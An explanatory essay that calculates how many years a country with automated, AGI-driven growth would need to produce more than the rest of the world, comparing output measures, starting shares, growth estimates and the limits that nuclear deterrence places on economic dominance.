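# How long an automated economy would take to outgrow the rest of the world

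## What outgrowing the rest of the world means, and the basic sum

A country outgrows the rest of the world when it starts to produce more than all other countries combined. The United States, the largest economy at market exchange rates, now produces about a quarter of the world total. The possibility has drawn attention because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. Combined with machines that do physical work, including building more machines, AGI might let an economy grow much faster than any large economy has so far. The first country to achieve this might be the only one growing at that pace for some years. The number of years it would need to outgrow the rest of the world can be calculated once the inputs are chosen.

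The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asked whether a country could gain such an advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He called the essay speculative and deliberately left out military responses. He tentatively concluded that the country leading in AI probably could, if it made a concerted effort to stop others from copying its technology. His main argument concerns growth that speeds up as an economy gets bigger, but the question also applies to growth at a steady rate.

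MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, worry that authoritarian countries might grow fastest, because their governments might reinvest more of their output or disregard environmental rules. A rapid industrial expansion could then shift power away from democracies, perhaps decisively. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) uses its title phrase to mean an early lead in AGI that becomes permanent because better technology brings wider deployment and more capital to reinvest. Uneven growth could also do harm even if no country came to dominate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that analysts since Thucydides have counted it among the causes of war.

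### Where to draw the line

From here on, outgrowing the rest of the world means passing 50% of a stated world total. The total needs stating because a country's share of world output depends on how one converts currencies, and its share of the world's factories or computer chips may differ from its share of output.

Half of world output is the natural threshold because a leader above it produces more than all other countries combined. Davidson uses it for a related reason. In his model, a country or trading bloc with more than half could stop trading with the rest of the world and still pull further ahead. He also considers higher shares. In his simplest model, where growth keeps accelerating and no technology crosses borders, the leader ends up with more than 99% of world output. When he allows other countries to copy the leader's technology, he is unsure whether even an American-led bloc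 would pass 90%.

The higher thresholds are closer to Bostrom's definition. At 50% of world output, a united rest of the world produces as much as the leader. At 90% it produces one ninth as much, and at 99% one ninety-ninth. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than the power to destroy, since it may require a position that no existing or future attack could threaten. A leader with just over half of world output would be far from such a position.

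### The sum

Write s for the leader's starting share, as a fraction of the total. The rest of the world has 1 − s. Dividing the first by the second gives the output ratio, s/(1 − s). A country with 25% faces a rest of the world with 75%, so its output ratio is one third. At half of the total the ratio is 1. The ratio therefore has to grow by a required multiple

M = (1 − s)/s

which for a 25% share is 3. The size of the world economy has dropped out, so nobody needs to forecast it.

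Now let both sides grow at steady continuous rates. After t years the leader's output has grown by a factor of e^(leader's rate × t), and the rest of the world's by e^(rest's rate × t). Dividing one by the other shows that the output ratio grows by e^(differential × t), where the growth differential is the leader's rate minus the rest's. The leader reaches half when this factor equals M. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

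years to reach half = ln(M) / differential

Log points are a convenient unit for the differential. One log point is a difference of 0.01 in natural logarithms, so a gap of 16 log points a year enters the formula as 0.16. The country with 25% of world output would match the output of the rest of the world after ln 3 (1.099) divided by 0.16, or about 6.9 years.

The gap is 16 log points a year if the leader grows at just under 21% a year and everyone else at 3%. Growth that fast is far outside the experience of large economies, but the literature does consider similar rates. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a scenario from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which full automation, spread over twenty years, raises growth from about 2% to 18% a year.

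The same reasoning gives the leader's share at any date:

share after t years = 1 / (1 + M × e^(−differential × t))

With M = 3 and a gap of 16 log points, the share goes from 25% to 35% after three years, 43% after five, 62% after ten and 89% after twenty. The share follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 50%, where the leader gains about four percentage points of world output a year. At 90% it gains less than one and a half a year, because little is left to gain.

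The wait therefore depends heavily on the choice of threshold. Readers can infer little about dates from a forecast that one country will "dominate the world economy" unless its author specifies a share of output. At 90% the output ratio is 9, so going from half to 90% adds ln 9, or 2.20, to the logarithm in the formula. For a country starting at 25%, this brings the total to 3.30. At the same gap, reaching 90% takes 20.6 years, three times as long as reaching a majority. Reaching 99% adds ln 99, or 4.60, to the original 1.10, and takes 35.6 years.

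Years to reach half of the world total, for a constant growth differential:

| Starting share | Required multiple | 3 log points a year | 10 log points a year | 16 log points a year | 66 log points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.67 | 57.8 | 17.3 | 10.8 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 4.00 | 46.2 | 13.9 | 8.7 | 2.1 |
| 25% | 3.00 | 36.6 | 11.0 | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 2.33 | 28.2 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.3 |

If the rest of the world grows at 3% a year, the four gaps correspond to a leader growing at about 6%, 14%, 21% and 99%, and at 99% its economy nearly doubles every year.

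Within the range of the table, the growth gap affects how long the leader takes more than its starting share does. Starting at 15% instead of 25% adds about four years when the gap is 16 log points. If the leader starts at 25%, reducing the gap from 16 log points to 3 adds about thirty years.

The formula also works for a company, and for totals other than output. Davidson imagines an AI company that has acquired $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before competitors match its AI. He puts the rest of the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, and its growth over nine months is small enough to ignore. The company's capital must therefore grow by a factor of 400. The natural logarithm of 400 is 5.99, so this requires growth of about 67 log points a month, close to a doubling every month. Davidson would bet against such a speed immediately after AGI, when he expects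 physical capital to double in about a year. At that rate the company would need 8.6 years. He later added a note that the nine months should start after a burst of AI-driven software progress, when the company's AI would be more capable, and that this made outgrowing the world more plausible.

### Percentages and log points

The most common mistake in this kind of calculation is to subtract one yearly growth rate from the other. Suppose a country starts with 25% of the world economy and grows 30% a year, while the rest of the world grows 3%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), thought economies could reach the higher rate by the end of the decade. Subtracting the rates gives 27 percentage points, and dividing ln 3 by 0.27 gives 4.1 years.

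The figure of 4.1 years is too short. Growth of 30% a year multiplies output by 1.30, and the natural logarithm of 1.30 is 0.262, or 26.2 log points. Growth of 3% is 2.96 log points. The gap is 23 log points, so the output ratio takes 4.7 years to triple. To check this without logarithms, multiply the ratio by 1.30/1.03, or 1.262, for each year. It reaches 2.54 times its starting value after four years and 3.20 times after five, so it triples during the fifth year. At 4.1 years the leader would have only 46% of total output.

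The error is small at ordinary growth rates but gets larger as growth speeds up, and fast growth is the case people want to use the sum for. If one economy doubles every year and the other grows at 3%, subtracting the rates gives a gap of 97 percentage points, but the true gap is 66 log points. The sum then gives a wait of 1.1 years, when the correct figure is 1.7.

A yearly growth rate r, written as a fraction, equals 100 × ln(1 + r) log points, so 10% a year is 9.5 log points. A doubling time of T years equals 69.3/T log points a year. Some economic models use continuous growth rates, which are already in log points, and converting them again would make the gap too small. Anyone checking a published estimate should first find out which kind of rate it uses.

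### When the gap changes from year to year

The formula still works if growth rates change from year to year, as expected, because log points, unlike percentages, add up over time. Two years of 10% growth make 21%, not 20%. In log points, each of those years is 9.5 and the total is 19, which is 100 × ln(1.21). So the leader reaches half of world output when the yearly gaps in growth add up to ln(M), which is 110 log points for a leader that starts with a 25% share.

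Suppose automation spreads slowly at first and the gap is 5 log points in the first year, then 15, 30 and 60. The sum is 110, so the leader reaches half at the end of the fourth year. If the same four gaps came in reverse order, it would reach half on the same date, but its share after one year would be 38% instead of 26%. If the rest of the world grows faster in some year, for example because the leader has cut itself off from suppliers it needs, the gap for that year is negative.

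A lead can end too early for a country to outgrow the rest of the world. If a growth gap of 16 log points a year lasts five years and then closes, it adds up to 80 log points, and the leader's share stops at 43%. Predicting that a country will outgrow the world therefore requires showing that the gap will add up to the necessary total before its rivals begin to grow as fast, not just that its growth rate will be high.

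### What a majority of world output would not settle

A leader that passed 50% could later lose its majority. Davidson expects that a leader which reached the limits of technology would stop growing and others would catch up, unless it had used its lead to take unclaimed resources, especially in space. A majority also would not necessarily enable the leader to make other countries obey.

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, put this second objection to Davidson. Before nuclear weapons, he argued, a state's ability to resist coercion depended on the size of its economy, because a large population and an advanced economy supported large, modern forces. A secure second strike, the capacity to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force, breaks that link. He and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national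 security, made the case at length in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), a podcast episode from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In their account, the "balance of nerves" matters more between nuclear powers than the balance of power, so the side that cares more about the outcome, and will run the greater risk of escalation, tends to prevail.

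In their examples, the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, which gives the United States about 94% of the two countries' combined output. The United States and South Korea together produce about 1,000 times as much as North Korea, or 99.9% of the combined total. These shares passed 90% and 99% respectively long ago, yet the richer countries still cannot force Moscow or Pyongyang to give way on what those two governments care about most. Winter-Levy adds that the United States lost in Vietnam and to the Taliban despite overwhelming technological superiority, and neither opponent had nuclear weapons.

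Davidson accepted that he had overlooked deterrence. He replied that so large an economic lead would bring an equally large technological one, which at some point would probably let the leader take away its rivals' second-strike capability, though he granted that this was more speculative. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, likewise argues that a big enough lead in AI could let one power disarm another. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world if deterrence holds, but that the losers are in grave danger if it fails.

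Disarming a nuclear rival would be hard. Lalwani says an attacker could destroy every enemy weapon at once, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or build missile defences that nothing gets through. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be ruinous. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres down, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. British submarines carry sealed instructions to follow if the government no longer exists. No attacker could rehearse the operation against the real targets. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts. However, American policy has long treated the loss of two cities as very different from the loss of twenty, and on that view even a partial ability to disarm a rival is worth having.

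Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that very fast progress could change their conclusion. They say the outcome depends on whether the leader's advantage grows faster than its rivals can adapt. Rivals might not see improvements in the software the leader uses to analyse intelligence it already has. They would see millions of ocean sensors or a continental missile shield, and could respond with more launchers and decoys without being at the technological frontier. An economic route to dominance depends heavily on such visible construction. If the gap in annual growth rates is 16 log points, a country starting with a quarter of world output takes nearly seven years to reach half, and its rivals can prepare throughout. At 66 log points they have twenty months, and Davidson's reply is much stronger. Even then, disarming rivals would depend on the leader's technology, and the sum doesn't show that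 the leader would gain that ability in the year its output passes 50%.

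## Choosing a measure and a starting share

The required multiple, (1 − s)/s, depends on which world total s is a share of. The United States starts closer to half than China does when output is converted at market exchange rates, but China starts closer at purchasing power parity and on the usual measures of industry. China already makes more than half of the world's steel.

### Market exchange rates and purchasing power

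The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts world output in 2026 at $128.0 trillion at market exchange rates. The United States produces $32.6 trillion of it, or 25.5%, and China $21.5 trillion, or 16.8%. The required multiple is therefore 2.9 for the United States and 4.9 for China. With a growth gap of 16 log points a year, the United States would reach half of world output in 6.7 years and China in 10.0. China's share excludes Hong Kong and Macau, which would add 0.4 percentage points.

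To convert output at purchasing power parity (PPP), statisticians price similar goods and services in each country and use the rate that makes them cost the same, instead of the market exchange rate. Rent, meals and building work cost less in China than in the United States, so Chinese output is worth about twice as much at PPP as at market rates. The IMF's 2026 estimate for China is $44.6 trillion out of a world total of $224.3 trillion, or 19.9%. American output is still $32.6 trillion, because PPP uses American prices as its standard, but that is only 14.6% of the PPP total. China's required multiple falls to 4.0 and the American one rises to 5.9. At the same gap of 16 log points, China would need 8.7 years and the United States 11.1.

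The reversal appears in more than one year's estimates. The World Bank's *ICP 2021*, which reports the results of an international price survey, put China's share of world output at PPP at 18.9% in 2021 and the United States' at 15.5%. It found that high prices raise North America's share at market rates by nearly ten percentage points. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts the 2025 shares at PPP at 19.6% for China and 14.6% for the United States.

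Market exchange rates are the better guide to what a country can buy abroad. A leader that needs Dutch chip-making machines or Australian ore pays for them at the market rate, and cheap rents at home don't lower the price. But exchange rates also move for reasons unrelated to production. If the yuan rose by 10% against every other currency, China's share would go from 16.8% to 18.2% even if its output stayed the same.

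PPP comes closer to measuring the volume of goods and services that a country produces for itself, including its soldiers' work and the weapons it makes at home. But most of that volume is consumption, and the quality of goods is hard to compare across countries. A PPP share is therefore a better measure of how much an economy provides for its people than of how fast it could build robots.

### Industrial capacity

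Industrial output is the natural measure of the ability to build machines and arms. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that physical output is a better guide than GDP to what is at stake, because military power and material abundance depend on how much gets built. He used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and found that an automated economy growing as fast as it can would mostly make machinery, materials, energy and factories. Its growth rate would not depend on whether AI can replace doctors or lawyers, which makes a large part of GDP irrelevant for this purpose.

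Binder gives no shares by country, but several organisations publish the figures needed to calculate them. In World Bank data for 2024, China has about 28% of the world's manufacturing value added (factories' sales minus their spending on materials and other inputs) and the United States about 17%. Ember, an energy think tank, reports that China generated about a third of the world's electricity that year and the United States about a seventh. The World Steel Association counted 1,883 million tonnes of crude steel made that year, about 1,005 million of them in China and about 80 million in the United States. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, 295,000 of them in China and about 34,000 in the United States.

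| Measure | Source and year | US share | US required multiple | China's share | China's required multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP at market exchange rates | IMF, 2026 | 25.5% | 2.9 | 16.8% | 4.9 |
| GDP at PPP | IMF, 2026 | 14.6% | 5.9 | 19.9% | 4.0 |
| Manufacturing value added | World Bank, 2024 | about 17% | 4.9 | about 28% | 2.6 |
| Electricity generation | Ember, 2024 | about 14% | 6.1 | about 33% | 2.0 |
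| Crude steel | World Steel Association, 2024 | about 4% | 23 | about 53% | 0.9 |
| Industrial robots installed in the year | International Federation of Robotics, 2024 | about 6% | 15 | about 54% | 0.8 |

A required multiple below 1 means the country has already passed half. The industrial figures are two years older than the GDP figures, but the differences between the two countries are so wide that two years of ordinary change probably wouldn't reverse any of them.

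Manufacturing value added is the broadest of the four industrial measures, covering everything from food processing to machine tools. It probably understates how much Chinese factories produce, because it converts output at market exchange rates.

Electricity avoids this trouble, since a kilowatt-hour is the same everywhere. A country's share of electricity may also be the hardest share to change. In Binder's model of the build-out after AGI, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, because the industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment, while robot production goes from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years. A country that starts with twice as much electricity as its rival would probably keep that lead longer than it would keep a lead in robots.

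Steel and robots need more caution as measures. Much of China's steel has gone into buildings, and China's majority share has not given it a dominant position in the world economy. A count of installed robots shows where they are used, which may not be where they were made. Most of them are also the older kind Binder describes, arms that could not see or think and that engineers had to program for every motion. The count is a better measure of how many factories are used to working with robots than of how many robots a country could build after AGI.

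Investment could also stand in for the capacity to build, because it is the part of output that becomes new buildings and equipment. EAC-PM's *The World in PPP* (2026), a paper by the Indian prime minister's economic advisers, puts China's share of world investment at almost 30%, up from 6.4% in 1992. A 30% share has a required multiple of 2.3. But investment reflects how much a country chooses to save as well as what it can make. Binder notes that the American economy today consumes about four-fifths of its output, since extra factories would have no workers to staff them. If robots could staff those factories, the United States could quickly raise its share of investment by consuming less.

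Excluding steel and robots, a gap of 16 log points would bring China to half in 4.3 years on electricity and 10.0 years on market-rate GDP. The United States would take from 6.7 years on market-rate GDP to 11.3 on electricity. Market-rate GDP is the measure most favourable to the United States and electricity is close to the least favourable, so a forecast that reports only one of them tilts the comparison. Manufacturing and electricity are better starting points for estimating which country could arm itself faster, while market-rate GDP is better for estimating which could outbid the other for foreign chips.

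### The United States with its allies

In his Forethought essay, Davidson puts the United States and its allies at more than 50% of world GDP. Current figures support this at market exchange rates. In the IMF's estimates for 2026, the 32 NATO members, including the United States, account for 49.5% of world output. Adding Japan, South Korea and Australia, which have their own defence treaties with the United States, brings the total to 56.3%.

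At PPP the same 35 countries have only 39.0% of world output. To reach half, their output would have to grow by a factor of 1.6 relative to the rest of the world's, which would take 2.8 years with a growth gap of 16 log points a year. So the claim that America and its allies already have a majority holds for their buying power but not for the volume of what they produce.

The majority also depends on the European Union. Without its members, the bloc's share at market rates falls from 56.3% to 39.6%. Some authors use the IMF's group of advanced economies as a proxy for the American side, and its totals are close: 58.0% at market rates and 39.1% at PPP. But that group includes Switzerland, Austria and Hong Kong, which are not American allies, and omits two allies, Poland and Turkey.

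A calculation that starts from the bloc's share must also use the bloc's growth rate. The United States produces 45% of the bloc's output at market exchange rates. If it grew at 21% a year while the rest of the world, including its allies, grew at 3%, the bloc would at first grow at about 11%. The bloc's growth would exceed outsiders' by under 8 log points a year instead of 16, though the gap would widen as the American share of the bloc rose. The whole bloc would grow at 21% only if the United States shared its AI with its allies and they automated at the same pace.

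### Shares and growth rates that don't match

The same care applies to a single country, because its share and growth rate often come from different tables, which may measure different things.

The IMF weights countries by their output at PPP when it averages their growth. SteelOrbis' *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026* (2026) reports the IMF's October 2026 forecasts of 3.1% growth this year for the world economy and 4.5% for China. Removing China from the average leaves growth of about 2.8% for the rest of the world, 1.7 log points below China's. If that gap lasted, China would need 82 years to reach half of world output at PPP.

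Combining the same gap with China's 16.8% share at market rates would give 94 years, which is wrong because the gap was calculated using the other measure. At market rates, poorer countries, which tend to grow faster, count for less in the average, so the rest of the world grows more slowly and China's lead over it is wider. Reweighting the IMF's forecasts for the two countries and for advanced and emerging economies by market-rate output gives a gap of about 2 log points, which brings the wait back to about 80 years. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) includes an overview at market exchange rate weights, so a forecaster can get matching figures.

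With automation the mismatch can change who comes first. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, which is 66 log points a year faster than a world growing at 3%. Combined with shares of market-rate GDP, this puts the United States at half in 1.6 years and China in 2.4. But the estimate concerns physical production. With shares of manufacturing, the United States needs 2.4 years and China 1.4. (Both versions pretend that all of the leader's industry is automated from the first day, which Binder does not expect.)

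A reader can catch this mistake in a published estimate by finding the world total used to calculate the share. A total near $128 trillion for 2026 means the estimate uses market exchange rates, and one near $224 trillion means it uses PPP. The reader can then check that the growth rate describes the same kind of output and uses the same weights.

### Fast growth at old prices

Even when the measure and the starting share match, they can mislead if the goods whose output grows fastest also become cheap. Binder does not try to convert his estimate into GDP because, when machines produce everything, including more machines, goods become so cheap that the prices needed for the conversion no longer hold.

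A world with two goods is enough to show the effect. The leader makes 10 machines and 15 units of services a year, and the rest of the world makes 30 machines and 45 units of services. Each machine and each unit of services costs $1, so the leader produces $25 of the world's $100 of output, a share of 25%. The leader then automates its factories and makes 100 machines a year, and the price of a machine falls to $0.20 everywhere, while everything else stays the same.

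| | Leader's machines | Leader's services | Rest's machines | Rest's services | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10 | $15 | $30 | $45 | 25% |
| After, at old prices | $100 | $15 | $30 | $45 | 61% |
| After, at current prices | $20 | $15 | $6 | $45 | 41% |

Measured at old prices, the leader has outgrown the rest of the world. At current prices, its output is still well short of the rest of the world's, because ten times as many machines bring in only twice as much money. It now makes 100 of the world's 130 machines, or 77%. If the machines are drones, its rivals have more reason to worry about that share than about its share of output at either set of prices.

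Official growth figures fall between growth measured at old prices and growth measured at new ones. American statisticians calculate real growth between two years by averaging growth at the earlier year's prices with growth at the later year's, and then link the years in a chain. In the example, the leader's output grows 4.6-fold at old prices (from $25 to $115) and 2.1-fold at new ones (from $17 to $35). Their average is the square root of the two multiplied together, or 3.1. That is slightly more than the required multiple of 3, so by this formula the leader would have just passed half of the world's real output, in a year when its output was worth 41% of the world's. Both figures can be correct because the formula measures real output, and the leader can produce most of the world's real output while still earning much less than half of its income.

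A distant base year is the usual sign of the problem. The IMF lists 2015 as the base year for China's real GDP and doesn't list a chain-weighted method, whereas Australia and Canada have chain-weighted their figures since 1980. If the Chinese goods whose output has risen fastest since 2015 have also fallen most in price, measuring growth at 2015 prices gives them too much weight. Another sign is a forecast that presents a doubling time for robots or factories as GDP growth.

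In the first years of automation, old prices could instead understate the value of the leader's industrial output. Binder expects investors to bid against one another for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise before they fell.

### Output on a country's soil and output its firms own

GDP counts production where it takes place, whoever owns the factory. Davidson describes a case in which AI systems built in the United States instruct workers in Germany on how to use existing German machines to make robots. That manufacturing would count toward German GDP. Because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, Davidson thinks most manufacturing after AGI would take place abroad even if the United States had a big lead in AI. This pattern would persist because each generation of robots would build the next one nearby.

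Who earns the money depends on competition. If a single American company sold the AI, it could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains. If several companies competed, Davidson thinks the German manufacturers might keep most of them. The American share of world GDP also depends on how the companies' income is recorded, even when production and income are the same. Suppose American AI raises the output of foreign factories by $20 trillion a year, bringing world output to $148 trillion, and American firms receive half of the increase. If the firms charge a fee for a service supplied from the United States, the $10 trillion counts as an American export and the American share is 28.8%. If they own the factories and take the same sum as profit, all $20 trillion counts as foreign output and the American share is 22.1%.

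Gross national income (GNI) corrects for this by adding what a country's residents earn abroad and subtracting what foreigners earn within its borders, so the American share is 28.8% under either arrangement. If a forecast counts companies by their headquarters and then presents the result as a share of GDP, it probably treats ownership as location. Even if American firms ran 70% of the world's advanced AI, much less than 70% of its output could count toward American GDP.

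Which count to use again depends on the purpose. The owner's country can tax and spend the profits, so GNI at market rates is the better guide to what it can buy. Location matters more for the capacity to make arms, because in a crisis the German government could take over an American-owned factory on its territory, and the shareholders could not move it. But location may matter less if American companies control the software. Davidson asks whether they could instruct their AIs not to help foreign firms copy the new technologies. If they could also switch the AIs off from abroad, a factory that Germany seized might no longer run.

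## Estimating the growth differential

If growth rates stay as they are, the United States will never produce more than the rest of the world, and China will need most of a century or longer. Whether either could do so sooner depends on how much automation speeds up growth. Estimates of this effect range from an extra tenth of a percentage point a year to a doubling of output every year.

### The gap today

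dpa-AFX's *IMF Raises Global Growth Outlook Despite Geopolitical Tensions* (2026) gives the IMF's October forecasts. American output grows by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027. China's grows by 4.5% and then 4.0%, and the world's by 3.1% and then 3.4%.

The United States produces 14.6% of world output at PPP. The rest of the world grows by 3.2% in 2026, and American growth is 0.9 log points lower. If that gap persisted, the American share would fall to 12.5% in twenty years and never reach half. At market exchange rates, the IMF's April forecast in *Global Economy Tested Again* (2026) is 2.6% world growth. This implies about 2.7% for the rest of the world, which narrows the American shortfall to 0.4 log points.

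China's growth gap is positive but shrinks from the 1.7 log points calculated above for 2026 to 0.7 in 2027, as China slows and the rest of the world speeds up. If the smaller gap lasted, China would need about 190 years to reach half of world output at PPP, instead of 82. Part of the change is temporary, because other countries are recovering from the energy shock of the war in the Middle East. China's slowdown looks more lasting. The IMF attributes it to a long housing slump, a shrinking labour force, falling returns on investment and slower productivity growth.

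These forecasts already include a boom in AI investment. Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports that the IMF raised them largely because of it. But American companies import much of the equipment they install, which offsets part of the gain to American GDP and raises growth in suppliers such as South Korea, Malaysia and Thailand. So far, AI has not given the United States a positive gap. At PPP, AI would have to add 0.9 log points a year to stop the American share from falling.

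### Forecasts of small and moderate effects

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than that. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on each. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) gives Acemoglu's result as 0.10 to 0.16 percentage points of extra growth a year over a decade. Even the higher figure would leave American growth below 2.5%. Binder objects that an estimate of this size in effect assumes AI will keep its 2023 abilities for ten years. This is a good objection if the question is what AGI would do. Acemoglu's estimate is for tools that help with some tasks, so it isn't evidence that an automated economy would grow slowly.

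Tobias Sytsma of RAND simulated both possibilities for 2025 to 2045. In one version of his model, AI only helps people produce things and do research. In the other, AI agents can also replace people, and the number of agents rises with investment in computer hardware. Output depends on capital, labour and technology. Agents count as labour and also work as researchers, although each new idea is harder to find than the last. Since nobody knows how much hardware an agent will need or how productive it will be, Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values. In some runs an agent does the work of one person, and in others the work of ten.

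In Sytsma's model, growth averages 1.8% a year without AI, 2.0% with AI tools and 5.8% with AI agents. The headline result is the difference of 3.8 percentage points between the last two, which compares the same economy under different conditions. It would equal the gap between the leader and other countries only if the leader used agents and the others grew at 2.0%. If the rest of the world grew at 3%, a leader using agents would outgrow it by 2.7 log points a year. Sytsma warns that the model has no other countries, no trade and no spread of technology across borders. It also assumes that the agents are safe and the transition is smooth, and he presents the result as a boundary case.

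His average for the size of the economy in 2045 is also a poor guide to whether a country starting at 25% would pass half by then, because a few runs with explosive growth raise it. On average, the economy with agents is about 3.6 times as large as the one with tools in 2045, which is above the required multiple of 3. But twenty years of growth at 5.8% instead of 2.0% makes an economy only 2.1 times as large. The median growth rate with agents is 4.6%. At that rate, with the rest of the world growing at 2.0%, the leader's share in 2045 would be 36%.

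The runs differ mainly in how many agents a given amount of hardware supports and how much of output goes into hardware. Where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, growth barely improves. Where they make up 90% or more, the economy with agents is growing at least 25 percentage points a year faster than the economy with tools by 2045. In about 2% of runs, the economy with agents grows slightly more slowly. An average rate for the whole period therefore obscures the slow early years and how widely the runs differ by the end. The average is consistent with a guess Sytsma cites from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that AGI could plausibly bring growth of about 5% a year.

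### Growth from reinvestment

Much higher estimates come from models in which machines do all the work and the economy reinvests a large part of what it makes. Each year the stock of capital (machines, buildings, computers) rises by the amount invested and falls by the amount that wears out. Dividing by the stock itself gives

growth = investment share × output per unit of capital − depreciation

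where depreciation is the fraction of the stock that wears out in a year. Today this equation describes the growth of capital but not of output, because extra machines produce little without extra workers. If machines could do all the work, twice as many machines would make twice as much, and output would grow as fast as capital.

Korinek and Suh's 18% a year comes from a closely related formula, (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10)/2. The 0.50 is the yearly output, in dollars, from each dollar of capital, the 0.04 is people's impatience to consume, and the 0.10 is depreciation. The 2 measures how much people dislike having little now and a lot later, which makes them less willing to save. The formula gives a continuous rate, so the 18% is already 18 log points.

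To grow at 18%, an automated economy would have to invest 56% of its output, since 0.56 × 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.18. Americans now invest about a fifth. With the same productivity and depreciation, an automated economy that invested a fifth would not grow at all, and one that invested a quarter would grow at 2.5%. The estimate therefore depends as much on higher saving as on automation. This probably explains part of the gap between Korinek and Suh's result and Sytsma's, because Sytsma holds investment in ordinary capital at 20% to 30% of output even after agents arrive.

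Binder derives output per unit of capital from the American government's 2017 input-output tables, which cover 402 industries, and from companion tables of the equipment and buildings each industry held. He replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, which the economy must also produce. Using a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann, he finds that such an economy, growing as fast as it can, would double its output about once a year. Tables for other advanced economies give similar results. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the rate, because they are a small part of output.

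A yearly doubling requires the economy to reinvest everything. If it reinvests half, Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months. In the simple formula, halving the investment share halves the first term but leaves depreciation unchanged, so growth falls by more than half and the doubling time rises from one year to more than 24 months. With 5% depreciation it is about 26 months, and a country starting at 25% would take 3.8 years to reach half, instead of the 2.8 implied by Binder's figure. Binder doesn't explain why the 20-month figure is lower than the formula's. One possible reason is construction time, which holds back a fast-growing economy more than a slow one.

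In Binder's estimate, construction delays lengthen the doubling time, though it stays well under two years. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs brings it closer to two years. Binder considers the estimate conservative because it assumes no new technology and keeps production methods designed around human workers. But it leaves out the rising cost of raw materials as the best deposits run out.

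The largest correction is for the initial period, because these rates apply to an economy that has already automated. Using a simpler model with 71 sectors, Binder finds that total production would take several years to double for the first time after AGI, because few autonomous robots exist and the machine tools for making more are scarce. If the first doubling takes four years and later ones take one year each, a country starting at 25% of world output reaches half after 4.8 years. If the first doubling takes five years and later ones take 20 months each, it reaches half after 6.4 years.

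Years to reach half of the world total from a 25% share, if the rest of the world grows at 3% a year:

| Estimate | Leader's growth | Gap (log points a year) | Years to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sytsma, AI tools, mean | 2.0% | −1.0 | never |
| IMF forecast, United States, 2026 | 2.3% | −0.7 | never |
| The same plus Acemoglu's AI effect | 2.4% to 2.5% | −0.6 to −0.5 | never |
| IMF forecast, China, 2026 | 4.5% | 1.4 | 76 |
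| Sytsma, AI agents, median | 4.6% | 1.5 | 71 |
| Clark | 5% | 1.9 | 57 |
| Sytsma, AI agents, mean | 5.8% | 2.7 | 41 |
| Korinek and Suh | 18 log points | 15.0 | 7.3 |
| Binder, first doubling in four years | doubles in four years, then yearly | 14.4, then 66.4 | 4.8 |
| Binder, no fossil fuels | doubles in about two years | 31.7 | 3.5 |
| Binder, half reinvested | doubles in 20 months | 38.6 | 2.8 |
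| Binder, all reinvested | doubles yearly | 66.4 | 1.7 |

The rows for Binder concern physical output, so their 25% must be a share of industry, not of GDP. None of the rows includes growth that speeds up as an economy gets bigger, except to the extent that Sytsma's averages contain it.

The table has no estimates between 6% and 18%, the range in which the wait falls from decades to years. The rows near the top suit a forecaster who expects partial automation and ordinary saving. For one who expects full automation and heavy reinvestment, the best choice is probably the row with the slow start, near the bottom, because the three rows below it assume that the industrial system is complete on the first day.

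### When both sides have automated

Two countries with the same robots and the same AI can still grow at different rates if they invest different shares of their output. Suppose each starts with an annual output of $100 billion, produces 50 cents of output a year per dollar of capital, and loses 10% of its capital to depreciation each year. The first invests 60% of its output and grows at 20 log points a year, while the second invests 40% and grows at 10. After ten years the first produces $739 billion a year, 2.7 times the second's $272 billion. The first country's people initially consume less than the second's, $40 billion a year compared with $60 billion, but after about four years they consume more.

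The gap in growth rates equals the difference in investment shares multiplied by output per unit of capital. At Korinek and Suh's productivity, investing ten percentage points more of output adds 5 log points of growth a year. A country with a quarter of world output would then need 22 years to reach half, even if everyone automated on the same day. Binder's yearly doubling implies about 74 cents of output per dollar of capital. At that productivity, the same ten points add 7.4 log points a year, and the country would reach half in 15 years.

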